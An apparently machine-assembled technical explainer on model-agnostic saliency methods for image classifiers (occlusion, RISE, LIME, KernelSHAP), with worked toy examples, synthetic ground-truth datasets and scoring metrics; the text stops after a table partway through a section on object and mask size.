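# What synthetic experiments show about model-agnostic saliency methods

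## What do model-agnostic saliency methods compute?

A saliency map scores each pixel or region of an image by its importance to one output of a model. Model-agnostic saliency methods produce these maps from the model's inputs and outputs, without using its weights, gradients or internal activations. They hide parts of the image, run the model on what remains, and use the changes in the output to estimate how much each part mattered. Such a map can help a user find out whether a network that labels a photograph "cow" responds to the animal or to the grass around it.

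Saliency maps are hard to check because nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary photograph. Researchers therefore build artificial images in which they set the size, shape, contrast or texture of an object, so they know which region a correct map should mark. The result of such a test depends on what the method computes. Four common methods, occlusion, RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP, compute different quantities, so they can produce different maps for the same model and image even when each works as designed.

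### Classifiers and explainers

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one number for each class. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the standard convolutional kind, in which a colour image passes through a series of layers. Most layers apply learned filters to the previous layer's output, and a final step (the softmax) turns the result into a list of class probabilities, 1,000 of them in that paper's network. A saliency map always concerns a single number from the list. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) examined a photograph of two birds in which a network had also found a person, and the map for "person" showed that most of the evidence came from one of the birds. In this report, $f(x)$ denotes the number being studied for image $x$.

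An explainer is the method that produces the saliency map, and it is separate from the model. White-box explainers use the model's internals, and three of them are often compared with model-agnostic methods. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps (grids of activations) of a late convolutional layer, weights each by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds them up and keeps the positive part. Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a reference image, such as an all-black one, to the real image. It averages the gradient at each pixel along the way and multiplies that average by the pixel's total change. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network, dividing it at every layer among that layer's inputs so that the total stays the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey that gives the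 formulas for all three, places occlusion, RISE and LIME in a separate "perturbation" family and KernelSHAP in a "Shapley" family.

A black-box explainer (another name for a model-agnostic one) needs only the ability to run the model, as often as necessary, on images of its own making. All four methods make those images with masks. A mask $z$ has a 1 for each part of the picture that the explainer keeps and a 0 for each part that it hides, and the model then receives

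$$x_z = z \odot x + (1-z)\odot x',$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $x'$ holds the fill value, the colour or content that goes in place of a hidden part. Much of the literature calls $x'$ the baseline or the reference. What distinguishes the methods is which masks they try and what they do with the outputs.

### Occlusion

This is the oldest and simplest of the four. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded, for every position of the square, the probability that their network gave to the correct class. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" fall sharply, and with the face covered and the ball in view the network's top answer became "tennis ball". Their map plots the probability itself, so the important places are the ones with low values. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which also contains occlusion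 maps, stores the drop instead, and that has become the usual definition. For a patch $p$,

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus p}),$$

where $x_{\setminus p}$ is the image with the patch under the fill value. A positive score means that the model's output fell when the patch was covered. A negative score means that the output rose, which may happen where the patch contains evidence for a rival class.

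The patch moves by a fixed number of pixels, called the stride. If the stride is smaller than the patch, several patches can cover the same pixel, so the explainer needs a rule for turning patch scores into pixel scores. *Grad-CAM* assigns each drop to the pixel at the centre of the patch. The algorithm in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) starts from an empty map, adds the relative drop $1 - f(x_{\setminus p})/f(x)$ to every pixel under each patch, then divides the map by its total. Unlike *Grad-CAM*'s rule, this sum spreads each drop over the whole patch. It also gives higher scores to pixels that more patches cover, so pixels near the border score lower unless patches can extend past the edge.

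Both forms of occlusion measure how much removing one patch lowers the output when the rest of the image is intact, so they don't test the patch's effect with other parts of the image also missing.

### RISE

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) hides about half the picture at a time, at random. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of a pixel $\lambda$ as the mean output over all random masks that keep it:

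$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(x \odot m) \mid m(\lambda) = 1\,].$$

The intuition is that masks which happen to preserve the important pixels produce high outputs, so those pixels end up with high averages. The number of possible masks is far too large for an exact average. The explainer therefore draws $N$ masks $m_1,\dots,m_N$, each of which keeps a given pixel with probability $p$ (the keep rate), runs the model on each masked image and computes

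$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{pN}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(x \odot m_n)\, m_n(\lambda).$$

Only masks that keep $\lambda$ contribute to the sum, and $pN$ is the expected number of such masks. The map is thus a weighted sum of the masks, with the model's outputs as the weights.

Petsiuk and colleagues do not switch single pixels on and off. That would leave $2^{H\times W}$ possible masks for an image of $H \times W$ pixels, and slight changes to scattered pixels can swing a classifier's output for reasons that have little to do with the content of the picture. Instead they draw a coarse grid of 7 × 7 cells, set each cell to 1 with probability $p$, enlarge the grid smoothly to 256 × 256 pixels, and cut out a 224 × 224 window at a random offset. After the smoothing a mask has values between 0 and 1, so that many pixels go dim without going black. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that the reading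 of the score as "mean output when this pixel is included" is exact only if one ignores this step. (The same work writes $p$ for the probability of dropping a cell, the opposite of the convention in the original.)

One feature of the definition matters a good deal for anyone reading a RISE map. A pixel that has no influence on the model still gets a score, because the mean output over the masks that keep it is simply the mean output over all masks, and that is seldom zero. Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models*, show a map whose values run from 0.016 to 0.023 and another whose values run from 0.375 to 0.550. No fixed threshold could separate relevant from irrelevant pixels in both. Their remedy is to subtract the mean output over the masks that hide the pixel:

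$$S^{\mathrm{PN}}(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[f(x\odot m)\mid m(\lambda)=1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x\odot m)\mid m(\lambda)=0].$$

Plain RISE can only rank pixels within an image, whereas this version provably gives exactly 0 to a pixel whose presence never changes the output. It needs no extra runs of the model, since it only replaces the factor $m_n(\lambda)/p$ in the estimate with $(m_n(\lambda)-p)/(p(1-p))$.

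### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME fits a much simpler model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of one image, then takes the importance scores from the simpler model.

A standard segmentation algorithm first divides the picture into superpixels, groups of neighbouring and similar pixels that LIME keeps or hides as one unit. The explainer then samples masks over the superpixels. It draws at random how many superpixels to keep, then which ones, greys out the rest and runs the classifier. Each sample receives a weight according to its closeness to the original, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,x_z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ for images is the ordinary Euclidean (L2) distance and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off. Finally LIME chooses the coefficients $w$ that minimise

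$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\Big(f(x_z) - w_0 - \sum_j w_j z_j\Big)^2.$$

The coefficient $w_j$ is the score of superpixel $j$. (Ribeiro and colleagues write the linear model without the constant $w_0$, which later descriptions include.) To keep the explanation short, they limit it to $K$ superpixels. A procedure called the Lasso selects the $K$ most useful ones, and a least-squares fit then sets their coefficients. All other superpixels score zero. In Ribeiro and colleagues' example with Google's Inception network, $K$ was 10, and one explanation took around ten minutes in 2016.

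According to the paper, this method can fail in two ways. If a classifier labels sepia-toned images "retro", the presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain why. And if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the image being explained, there may be no faithful linear approximation, though the user can measure how well the linear model fits the sampled outputs.

### KernelSHAP

LIME's weights $\pi_x$ are a matter of judgement. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that one choice of weights makes the same kind of regression return the Shapley value, a quantity from game theory.

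The Shapley value divides the payoff of a group among its members. Let the members arrive one at a time in random order, and credit each with the amount by which the payoff rises on arrival. The average of that credit over all possible orders is the member's Shapley value. For images the members are usually superpixels and the payoff is the model's output. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the superpixels in the set $S$ are visible. Then, with $M$ superpixels in all, which form the set $N$,

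$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. Lundberg and Lee consider all explanations that, like LIME's, add up one score per visible part. They show that only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions together. Local accuracy requires the scores plus a constant to equal $f(x)$. Missingness requires a part already absent from the input to score zero. Consistency requires that a part's score not fall if the model changes so that the part contributes at least as much as before in every context. LIME's own weights violate local accuracy or consistency.

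The formula calls for a run of the model on every subset, $2^M$ of them, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 parts. KernelSHAP gets at the same numbers by fitting LIME's linear model, without the limit to $K$ superpixels, under the weights

$$\pi(z) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)},$$

where $|z|$ counts the visible parts. The weights are very uneven. With 50 superpixels, a mask that keeps a single one has weight 0.02, and a mask that keeps 25 has a weight of about $6\times10^{-16}$, although there are vastly more masks of the second sort. At $|z|=0$ and $|z|=M$ the weight is infinite, which forces the fit to match the model exactly on the fully hidden and the fully visible image. Over all masks the regression returns the Shapley values exactly. In practice the explainer samples a few thousand at most, and the scores are estimates. It may sample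 uniformly and apply the weights in the regression, or draw masks in proportion to the weights and fit without them; *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that the two amount to the same optimisation problem.

Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the model's average output over all inputs that agree with the visible part, which is hard to compute for photographs. Under the assumptions that the features are independent and the model is linear, this average reduces to one run on an image with mean values in the gaps. Sarpong and Commey call $v$ the value function and distinguish three versions of it. The conditional version averages over inputs consistent with what is visible, the interventional version averages over replacements drawn without regard to what is visible, and the single-reference version uses one fixed replacement. KernelSHAP with a single fill colour uses the single-reference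 version, so its results are Shapley values only for the game defined by that version.

### The user's settings

None of the four formulas is complete until someone fills in several blanks.

| Explainer | Parts it hides | Which masks | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Square patches of a chosen size | One per position; the stride sets how many | Rule for combining overlapping patches |
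| RISE | Cells of a coarse grid | $N$ random masks with keep rate $p$ | Whether to subtract the mean output for hidden pixels |
| LIME | Superpixels from a chosen segmentation | A chosen number of random samples | Kernel width $\sigma$, number $K$ of superpixels to report |
| KernelSHAP | Superpixels or other groups | A chosen number out of $2^M$ | Value function |

All four methods also need a value to replace hidden pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues multiply them by zero, while Zeiler and Fergus use grey. Descriptions of LIME differ. In the original paper, it greys out superpixels, whereas Lundberg and Lee describe it as substituting the average of neighbouring pixels. The user must also choose whether to explain the final probability or the raw class score before the softmax.

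The number of model evaluations also varies in published comparisons. In their 2018 experiments, Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 RISE masks for the VGG16 classifier and 8,000 for ResNet50, both with $p=0.5$, and 1,000 samples for LIME. Their sliding window of 64 × 64 pixels with stride 8 has 441 positions in a 224 × 224 image. *Grad-CAM* tried occluding squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps, based on one picture of a cat. Mask size, mask number and fill value can each change a map substantially even when the model stays the same, so Sarpong and Commey ask authors to report all such choices, including random seeds and any clipping or smoothing of the finished map.

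### A model with four cells

An example small enough to solve by hand shows how much the definitions differ. An image has four cells, A, B, C and D. The model outputs 1 if A and B are both visible and 0 otherwise, so C and D don't affect the output. Of the 16 possible masks, 4 keep both A and B.

For occlusion, the patch is the size of one cell. The model outputs 1 on the full image. Hiding either A or B lowers the output to 0, so each scores 1. Hiding C or D doesn't change the output, so both score 0.

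With $p=0.5$, RISE gives A a score of 0.5, because the model outputs 1 when A and B are both visible, and B is visible in half of the masks that keep A. B also scores 0.5 by the same reasoning. C and D each score 0.25, which is the model's mean output over all masks, because A and B are both visible in a quarter of the masks that keep C, and likewise for D. The gap depends on the keep rate, since in general A and B score $p$ while C and D score $p^2$. The scores are 0.9 and 0.81 at $p=0.9$, and 0.1 and 0.01 at $p=0.1$.

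For LIME, give all 16 masks equal weight, keep the constant term and put no limit on the number of cells. When every combination of cells occurs equally often, the best coefficient for a cell is the difference between the mean output with the cell visible and the mean output with it hidden. For A this is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and for C it is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. The constant comes out at −0.25. The fitted model is therefore $-0.25 + 0.5z_A + 0.5z_B$, which predicts 0.75 for the full image where the true output is 1. (The corrected RISE score of Hatakeyama and colleagues is the same difference of means, so it gives the same four numbers.)

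For KernelSHAP, the weights are 1/4 for masks that keep one or three cells and 1/8 for masks that keep two. The infinite weights force the constant to 0 and the four scores to add up to 1. By symmetry, A and B share a score $a$, and C and D share a score $c$, with $2a+2c=1$. The weighted squared error over the remaining 14 masks is then $\tfrac{3}{8}+3c^2$, which is smallest at $c=0$, so $a=0.5$. Averaging over the orders in which the cells can arrive gives the same answer faster, because A raises the output only if B is already there, and B comes before A in half of all orders.

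| Explainer | A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| RISE, $p=0.5$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All four methods rank A and B above C and D, and none of them is wrong. Occlusion measures how much the output drops when a cell is removed from the complete image. Removing either A or B reduces the output from 1 to 0, so each gets a score of 1, and the scores add up to twice the output. A cell's RISE score is the model's average output when that cell is present. Its LIME score is its slope in the best linear approximation of the model. KernelSHAP divides the output of 1 among the cells.

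KernelSHAP and equal-weight LIME agree only because of the example chosen. If the model needs A, B and C together, KernelSHAP gives each of them 1/3. Equal-weight LIME gives each 1/4, because it averages the effect of a cell over all combinations of the other cells, and the other two needed cells are both visible in a quarter of those combinations. Game theorists call this average the Banzhaf value. LIME's imitation has a constant of −0.25, so it predicts only 0.5 for the full image.

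The methods disagree more when either A or B is enough, as when a classifier can recognise an animal from its head or from its tail. Hiding only one of the two cells doesn't change the output, because the other is still visible, so occlusion with one-cell patches returns zero everywhere. RISE gives A and B a score of 1 and C and D a score of 0.75. LIME and KernelSHAP give 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, the same scores as for the model that needed both cells, so their maps don't distinguish the two models. An experiment that took A and B as the correct answer would record a complete failure for occlusion, even though occlusion correctly measured a drop of zero in the output.

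## How can an artificial image supply the right answer?

An outline of the cow in an ordinary photograph labelled "cow" may not be the correct saliency map, even though it is the obvious substitute for one. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, give two reasons. A classifier may rely on the surroundings. Earlier studies had found networks that missed a cow on a beach, and networks that reported a "herd of sheep" in a green, hilly landscape with no sheep in it. A classifier may also rely on only part of the object, and then a map of the whole animal fits the outline better than a map of the part the classifier used. Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Cards*, add that a model may be able to recognise an object from any of several separate parts, so that several quite different maps are all correct.

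A more careful outline would not solve this, because the model may rely on features outside it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that determine the label in the data from the features that influence the model's output, including any it should ignore. People call both ground truth. A saliency map is supposed to show what influences the model, so if a network relies on grass, a correct map marks the grass.

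With artificial images, an experimenter can either make the two coincide or measure the model's side directly. Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026), in *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI*, review such datasets under the name SAIG (synthetic artificial intelligence ground truth).

### Four ways to know what a model uses

The most direct method is to replace the neural network with a program that, say, counts the circles in an image and returns the number. The experimenter gives this program to the explainer as if it were a classifier. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2023) does this in one of its experiments. Because the program is written rather than learned, the experimenter knows which objects its output depends on. The test works only for model-agnostic explainers, since a counting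 program has no layers or gradients to inspect. The experimenter must also decide what the program returns for half a circle, because masks cut through objects, and that rule becomes part of the ground truth.

Alternatively, the experimenter uses the formula to label images and trains a network on the labels. This brings the test closer to real use, but it assumes that a network which predicts the labels well has also learned to use the features in the formula. CLEVR-XAI, the dataset of Arras and colleagues, is an example. Its network answers questions about rendered scenes of three to ten solid shapes on a plain grey surface. For "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" the ground truth is that sphere's pixels. The dataset has 39,761 questions about a single object and 100,000 more complex ones, for which the ground truth is less clear. If the question is how many objects stand to the left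 of the grey cube, the cube surely matters, but so might every object the network has to count or rule out. Because the ground truth for complex questions has no unique definition, Arras and colleagues made several masks for each one, from narrow to broad.

The images were also designed to limit shortcuts. The grey surface contains no information about the answer, and the shapes often stand close together or partly hide one another, which makes it harder for a network to rely on the empty space around a shape. High accuracy still cannot prove that the network learned no shortcut.

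Writing the network's weights by hand removes that doubt. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks for tables of numbers, each with one kind of behaviour, such as a weighted sum, a feature that cancels another, or a logical AND. These networks make no prediction errors, so a poor score cannot come from poor training. Model-agnostic explainers such as LIME use only a model's outputs, so they cannot distinguish such a network from a formula that returns the same number for every possible input. Building the network is still useful because white-box explainers can be tested on it too. One of them, DeepLIFT, compares a network's activations with those for a reference input. On one task, the version in the widely used Captum library had an error of 62.9 where the correct result was 0. Because the network was known to be correct, Lee and colleagues could trace the fault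 to the library.

The ground truth came from setting inputs to a fixed value, usually 0, which assumes that the explainer uses the same fill value. Even if it does, a bad score needs interpreting. On the AND task, KernelSHAP had a mean squared error of 0.355, while another Shapley estimator had 0.010. Both estimate the same Shapley values, so the gap probably comes from how they sample and not from the definition of the Shapley value. The image tests in XAI-Units use trained networks, not handwritten ones, and depend on the same assumption as CLEVR-XAI.

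The remaining route makes no assumption about what the network learned, because it measures the effect of each part. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, rendered 50 species of artificial bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. To find out how much the beak matters, they render the same scene without it and record the change in the class score:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x\setminus S_j),$$

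where $S_j$ is the part. A grey square over the beak would create an out-of-distribution image. Hesse and colleagues avoid this by including birds with missing parts among the 50,000 training images. Such a bird may fit several species, and the training labels give all of them equal probability.

This formula is the definition of occlusion, with a patch cut exactly to the part and filled with the real background. It therefore shares occlusion's flaw. When either of two parts is enough to identify the bird, both get a ground truth of zero, and KernelSHAP would score lower for dividing the credit between them. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their score for single parts assumes a simplified model that handles each part separately, which a real network need not do. They add a check that accepts any set of parts sufficient to identify the species.

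In their 2023 results, LIME identified the important parts about as completely as integrated gradients, but its scores did not accurately reflect how much each part mattered. They found that RISE tended to miss parts and attributed this to its coarse maps and the small size of the parts. The ranking of the explainers also changed with the network, with RISE and a gradient method, for example, swapping places.

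### Circles, squares and crosses with known weights

AIXI, the dataset that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues published in 2023, aims at more than the location of the relevant objects. It also assigns each one an amount of importance. Its images are 128 pixels square, with 50,000 for training and 2,000 for validation. In the version called AIXI-Shape, each contains up to two circles, two squares and two crosses of random size and position, all equally bright and never overlapping. (AIXI-Color has only circles, in three intensities.) The label is a weighted sum of counts,

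$$F(I) = 0.55\,g_1 + 0.27\,g_2 + 0.18\,g_3,$$

where $g_i$ is the number of objects of kind $i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/6 divided by their sum. (The paper's own division has 1/8 as the last term, which would give 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14.) They come from a function that Cortez and Embrechts devised for tables of numbers in 2013. The ground-truth map places each weight on the objects of that kind.

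If circles have weight 0.55 and squares 0.27, an image with two circles and one square has $g_1 = 1$, $g_2 = 0.5$ and $g_3 = 0$, so its label is 0.55 + 0.135 = 0.685. Erasing one circle lowers the label by 0.275, and erasing the square lowers it by 0.135. These drops are in the same ratio as the weights, so the ground truth agrees with the effect of removal.

Occlusion, Shapley values and the ground truth differ in the version that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues call *ssin*, which replaces each $g_i$ by $\sin(\tfrac{\pi}{2}g_i)$. Two circles together now contribute 0.55 and one alone contributes 0.55 × 0.707 = 0.389, so erasing one of the two lowers the output by only 0.161. Erasing the only square lowers it by 0.27 × 0.707 = 0.191. Object-sized occlusion would therefore rank the square above each circle, which is correct for the effect of removal. Shapley values reverse the order, giving each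 circle 0.275 and the square 0.191. The ground truth has the same order as the Shapley values, but its circle-to-square ratio of about two to one matches neither method. In 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues made the general point, in criticism of AIXI among others, that fixed weights describe how much a feature matters overall, while a saliency map describes one image.

The classification version has a worse problem. It outputs 1 if $g_1 - 0.5\,g_2 \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. An image that contains circles but no squares gets a 1, and so does every masked copy of it, even the copy with every object hidden. An explainer that hides whole objects therefore cannot find any effect, yet the ground-truth weights mark the circles as important. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues noticed that their worst results came from images where even hiding every object left the output unchanged. They attributed this to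 a limitation of occlusion, but the ground truth is at least as much at fault.

### Can LIME vouch for the ground truth?

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compared their maps with LIME's to confirm that their own were correct. They chose LIME partly because researchers had tested it widely, and they give its more than 5,000 citations as evidence. They modified LIME to try every combination of hidden objects instead of sampling combinations at random. This is feasible because each image contains at most six objects, which gives at most 2⁶ = 64 combinations.

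They used the earth mover's distance to measure how closely the maps agreed. It reflects how much importance has to move, and how far, to turn one map into the other. A distance of 0 means the maps are identical, and 1 is the worst case. For the plain weighted sum on AIXI-Shape, the distance was 0.87 with the smallest number of masks and 0.05 with all of them. When they replaced the formula with a trained convolutional network, the distance was 0.07. They concluded that their ground truth was correct.

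The argument is circular. It supports the ground truth by showing that it resembles LIME's maps, but it treats LIME as accurate because those maps approach the same ground truth as the number of masks grows. For the weighted sum, the two must agree anyway, because the formula adds up whole objects, this version of LIME hides whole objects, and a linear fit to a linear function returns its coefficients. Ordinary LIME would first have to find the objects with its superpixels, which the comparison doesn't test.

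The result for the trained network is more informative when read as a test of the network. Once LIME has tried all 64 combinations, it is little more than a regression on 64 measured outputs. The small distance then suggests that the network responds to the removal of objects roughly as the formula does, which is the assumption that needed checking. This is in effect part removal, as in FunnyBirds. It does not show how the network responds to half-hidden objects, which random masks and badly placed superpixels routinely produce.

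In a follow-up, *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023) described the method as validated and used it to compare thirteen explainers on TXUXI, a version with textured backgrounds. One of the thirteen was LIME, which had itself been used to help validate the method. Amiri, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, had earlier derived explanations from known equations to evaluate LIME. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues objected in 2026 that this work depends on LIME being correct, which they call widely debated, but the same objection applies to the AIXI check.

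### Part removal in the 2026 framework

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2026) drop fixed weights and return to removing parts. They turn the FunnyBirds into white silhouettes on black, leaving out three of the 50 species because they differed from others only in colour. The remaining 47 species have 47,470 images. The ground truth for a wing is the change in the network's output when the wing's pixels turn black. Because this change is measured on the trained network, it stays valid even when the network is mediocre. They also turn each silhouette into a time series by tracing its contour, and the classifier for those series had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of only 0.63.

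Their test on tables of numbers shows how much the definition of removal can determine which methods score well. Each of three features takes one of 101 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and "removing" a feature means lowering it by one step. The change in output over so small a step is nearly the gradient multiplied by the step size, so the white-box method that returns the gradient scored 0.98 out of 1. LIME scored 0.56 and KernelSHAP 0.60, but both used a fill value of 0, so they estimated the effect of lowering a feature all the way to zero rather than by one step. Their scores don't measure how well they estimated that effect.

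### Changing one property at a time

To explain why a map goes wrong, the experimenter has to change one property of the picture and hold everything else fixed, besides knowing the right answer for each image. Netherlands eScience Center's *Simple Geometric Shapes* (2021) is about the simplest starting point available. It has 10,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels, half with a circle and half with a triangle, in varying sizes and shades of grey on a uniform background. Each image has a class label but no ground-truth map. Because the background is uniform, the relevant pixels must lie on the shape or along its border, where a strip of background just outside the edge reveals the outline as well as a strip just inside it does. But the label doesn't show whether a network uses the corners, the edge or the filled interior.

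*Beyond the Veil of Similarity* (2024) tested a model trained on this set on series of images that differed in a single respect. One series shows 100 triangles at successive stages of a 120-degree turn. In others, 100 triangles and 100 circles fade into the background, and a triangle gradually becomes a circle. An equilateral triangle looks the same after a 120-degree turn, so the first and last saliency maps in the rotation series should match.

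The model also responds to these changes, and its response can be mistaken for a failure of the explainer. Suppose a network gives "circle" a probability of 0.98 for a bright circle, 0.60 for a faint one and 0.50 for an empty image. Covering the whole circle with a patch in the background shade turns either picture into the empty one, so occlusion returns 0.98 − 0.50 = 0.48 for the bright circle and 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 for the faint one. Occlusion measured the drop exactly in both cases, and the faint circle scored lower because the network was less confident about it. Someone who looked only at the maps would instead report that occlusion misses faint objects. Dividing each score by the difference between the outputs for the full and empty pictures gives 1 both times. Stretching each map to fill the range from 0 to 1 would also hide the difference, but it would magnify the noise in the faint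 circle's map.

The experimenter has to record the model's output at every step and for an image without the object. In a two-class network the probabilities sum to 1, so even an empty image gets a label. If the empty image gets 0.90 for "triangle" and a real triangle gets 0.95, hiding the triangle can lower the output by only 0.05. Hiding a circle that gets 0.95 can lower it by 0.85, because the empty image gets 0.10 for "circle". The circle's map would then be 17 times as strong for a reason unrelated to the explainer's ability to find triangles.

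LIME, SHAP and RISE can return different maps for the same image and model, as Boggust and colleagues point out, so each step needs several runs with new random seeds. Training is also random and has to be repeated too, because changing the explainer's seed doesn't capture that variation.

The image tests in *XAI-Units* give an idea of how much the model affects the result. They used white-box explainers on pictures of shapes or dinosaurs against textured backgrounds. When each object appeared equally often on each background, DeepLIFT placed 94% of its importance inside the object for a convolutional network. When certain objects usually appeared on certain backgrounds, DeepLIFT placed 52% there, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points over five training runs. According to Lee and colleagues, the network had learned to use the background, so the low figure may well describe the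 network accurately.

For a vision transformer, a network that relates patches across the whole image, DeepLIFT's figure was 71% even on the balanced set. The transformer may have used the background, or DeepLIFT may explain transformers badly, and the percentage alone does not show which. In FunnyBirds, Hesse and colleagues test background use more directly by removing background objects one at a time and reporting the proportion whose removal lowers the class score by less than 5%.

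### Scoring a map against the answer

Three scores recur in this literature. All three require maps without negative values, and the two that compare complete maps also require each map to sum to 1. Here, $e$ is the explainer's map and $g$ is the ground truth.

- The share of importance inside the object is the sum of $e$ over the object's pixels, divided by the sum of $e$ over the whole image. Arras and colleagues call it relevance mass accuracy.
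- The sum of pixelwise minima, $\sum_j \min(e_j, g_j)$, measures how much the two maps overlap. It is 1 for identical maps and 0 when they have no pixel in common.
- The earth mover's distance is the least work that turns $e$ into $g$, where work means the amount of importance moved times the distance it travels. Lower is better.

A simple example is a strip of six pixels with the object in pixels 2 and 3 and a ground truth of 0.5 on each. The table compares a map that marks half of the object, a blurred map, a map with a stray spot at the far end, and a flat map.

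| Map | Values | Share inside | Sum of minima | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | **1.00** | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Blur | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | **0.40** |
| Stray spot | 0, 0.35, 0.35, 0, 0, 0.3 | 0.70 | **0.70** | 1.05 |
| Flat | 1/6 in every pixel | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.33 |

Each score ranks a different map first. The share doesn't depend on how importance is spread within the object, so the fragment gets the maximum score. The sum of minima penalises the fragment for leaving pixel 3 empty, but counts an error next to the object the same as one at the other end of the strip. The earth mover's distance depends on how far away an error lies, and ranks the blur first. (The distances here are in pixels. Dividing by 5, the longest possible move, puts them on a scale from 0 to 1.) If a network really uses only pixel 2, the fragment is the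 correct map, but the sum of minima ranks it below the blur and the stray spot.

The flat map contains no information, yet its share inside equals the fraction of the strip that the object occupies. A large object therefore raises this score whatever the explainer does. The score also penalizes plain RISE, which gives positive scores even to irrelevant pixels. For the four-cell model that outputs 1 only when both A and B are visible, RISE's share inside A and B is 0.53 at a keep rate of 0.9, 0.67 at 0.5 and 0.91 at 0.1, though it ranks the cells identically each time. Arras and colleagues propose a score that avoids this by using only the ranking. For an object of $K$ pixels, their relevance rank accuracy is the fraction of the map's $K$ highest pixels that lie on the object. It would be 1 at all three keep rates.

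The same sort of disagreement appeared in a real experiment, which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues ran on silhouettes. LIME came last of six explainers on the sum of minima, with 0.29, just behind KernelSHAP and RISE at 0.34. On a ranking score, it came first with 0.93, while KernelSHAP had 0.85 and RISE 0.57. This score is a version of the area under the ROC curve that compares relevant pixels with randomly drawn ones and gives 0.5 for chance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that superpixels separate the bird cleanly from the black background, so LIME and KernelSHAP find the bird but divide the importance wrongly among its parts. The small differences on the sum of minima deserve little weight, since RISE's score had a standard deviation of 0.38. The settings also matter, because KernelSHAP had only 25 masks per image and RISE had 600, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues had used at least 4,000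 for RISE.

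## How do object size, mask size and the number of masks affect the map?

RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP hide parts of an image, divided into grid cells or superpixels, and a large object covers more of these units than a small one. The effect on the scores depends on the explainer and on how the model responds when only part of the object is visible.

### An object that covers k cells

Suppose that an object covers $k$ cells of a RISE grid and that each mask keeps each cell independently with probability $p$. The model ignores the background, and it outputs 1 when the whole object is visible and 0 when none of it is. Three simple models fit this description but differ when only part of the object is visible. The first outputs 1 only if all $k$ cells are visible, the second outputs 1 if at least one is visible, and the third outputs the fraction of the $k$ cells that are visible.

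A cell's RISE score is the mean output over the masks that keep it. For a background cell, this equals the mean output over all masks. The object stands out because of the gap between an object cell's score and a background cell's.

| Model's response | Object cell | Background cell | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs every cell | $p^{k-1}$ | $p^k$ | $p^{k-1}(1-p)$ |
| Any cell is enough | $1$ | $1-(1-p)^k$ | $(1-p)^k$ |
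| Cells add up | $\frac{1+(k-1)p}{k}$ | $p$ | $\frac{1-p}{k}$ |

The next table lists the gap at $p=0.5$ alongside an object cell's Shapley value and its occlusion score for a one-cell patch.

| Model's response | $k$ | RISE gap | Shapley value | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three models | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Needs every cell | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Needs every cell | 8 | 0.0039 | 0.125 | 1 |
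| Any cell is enough | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Any cell is enough | 8 | 0.0039 | 0.125 | 0 |
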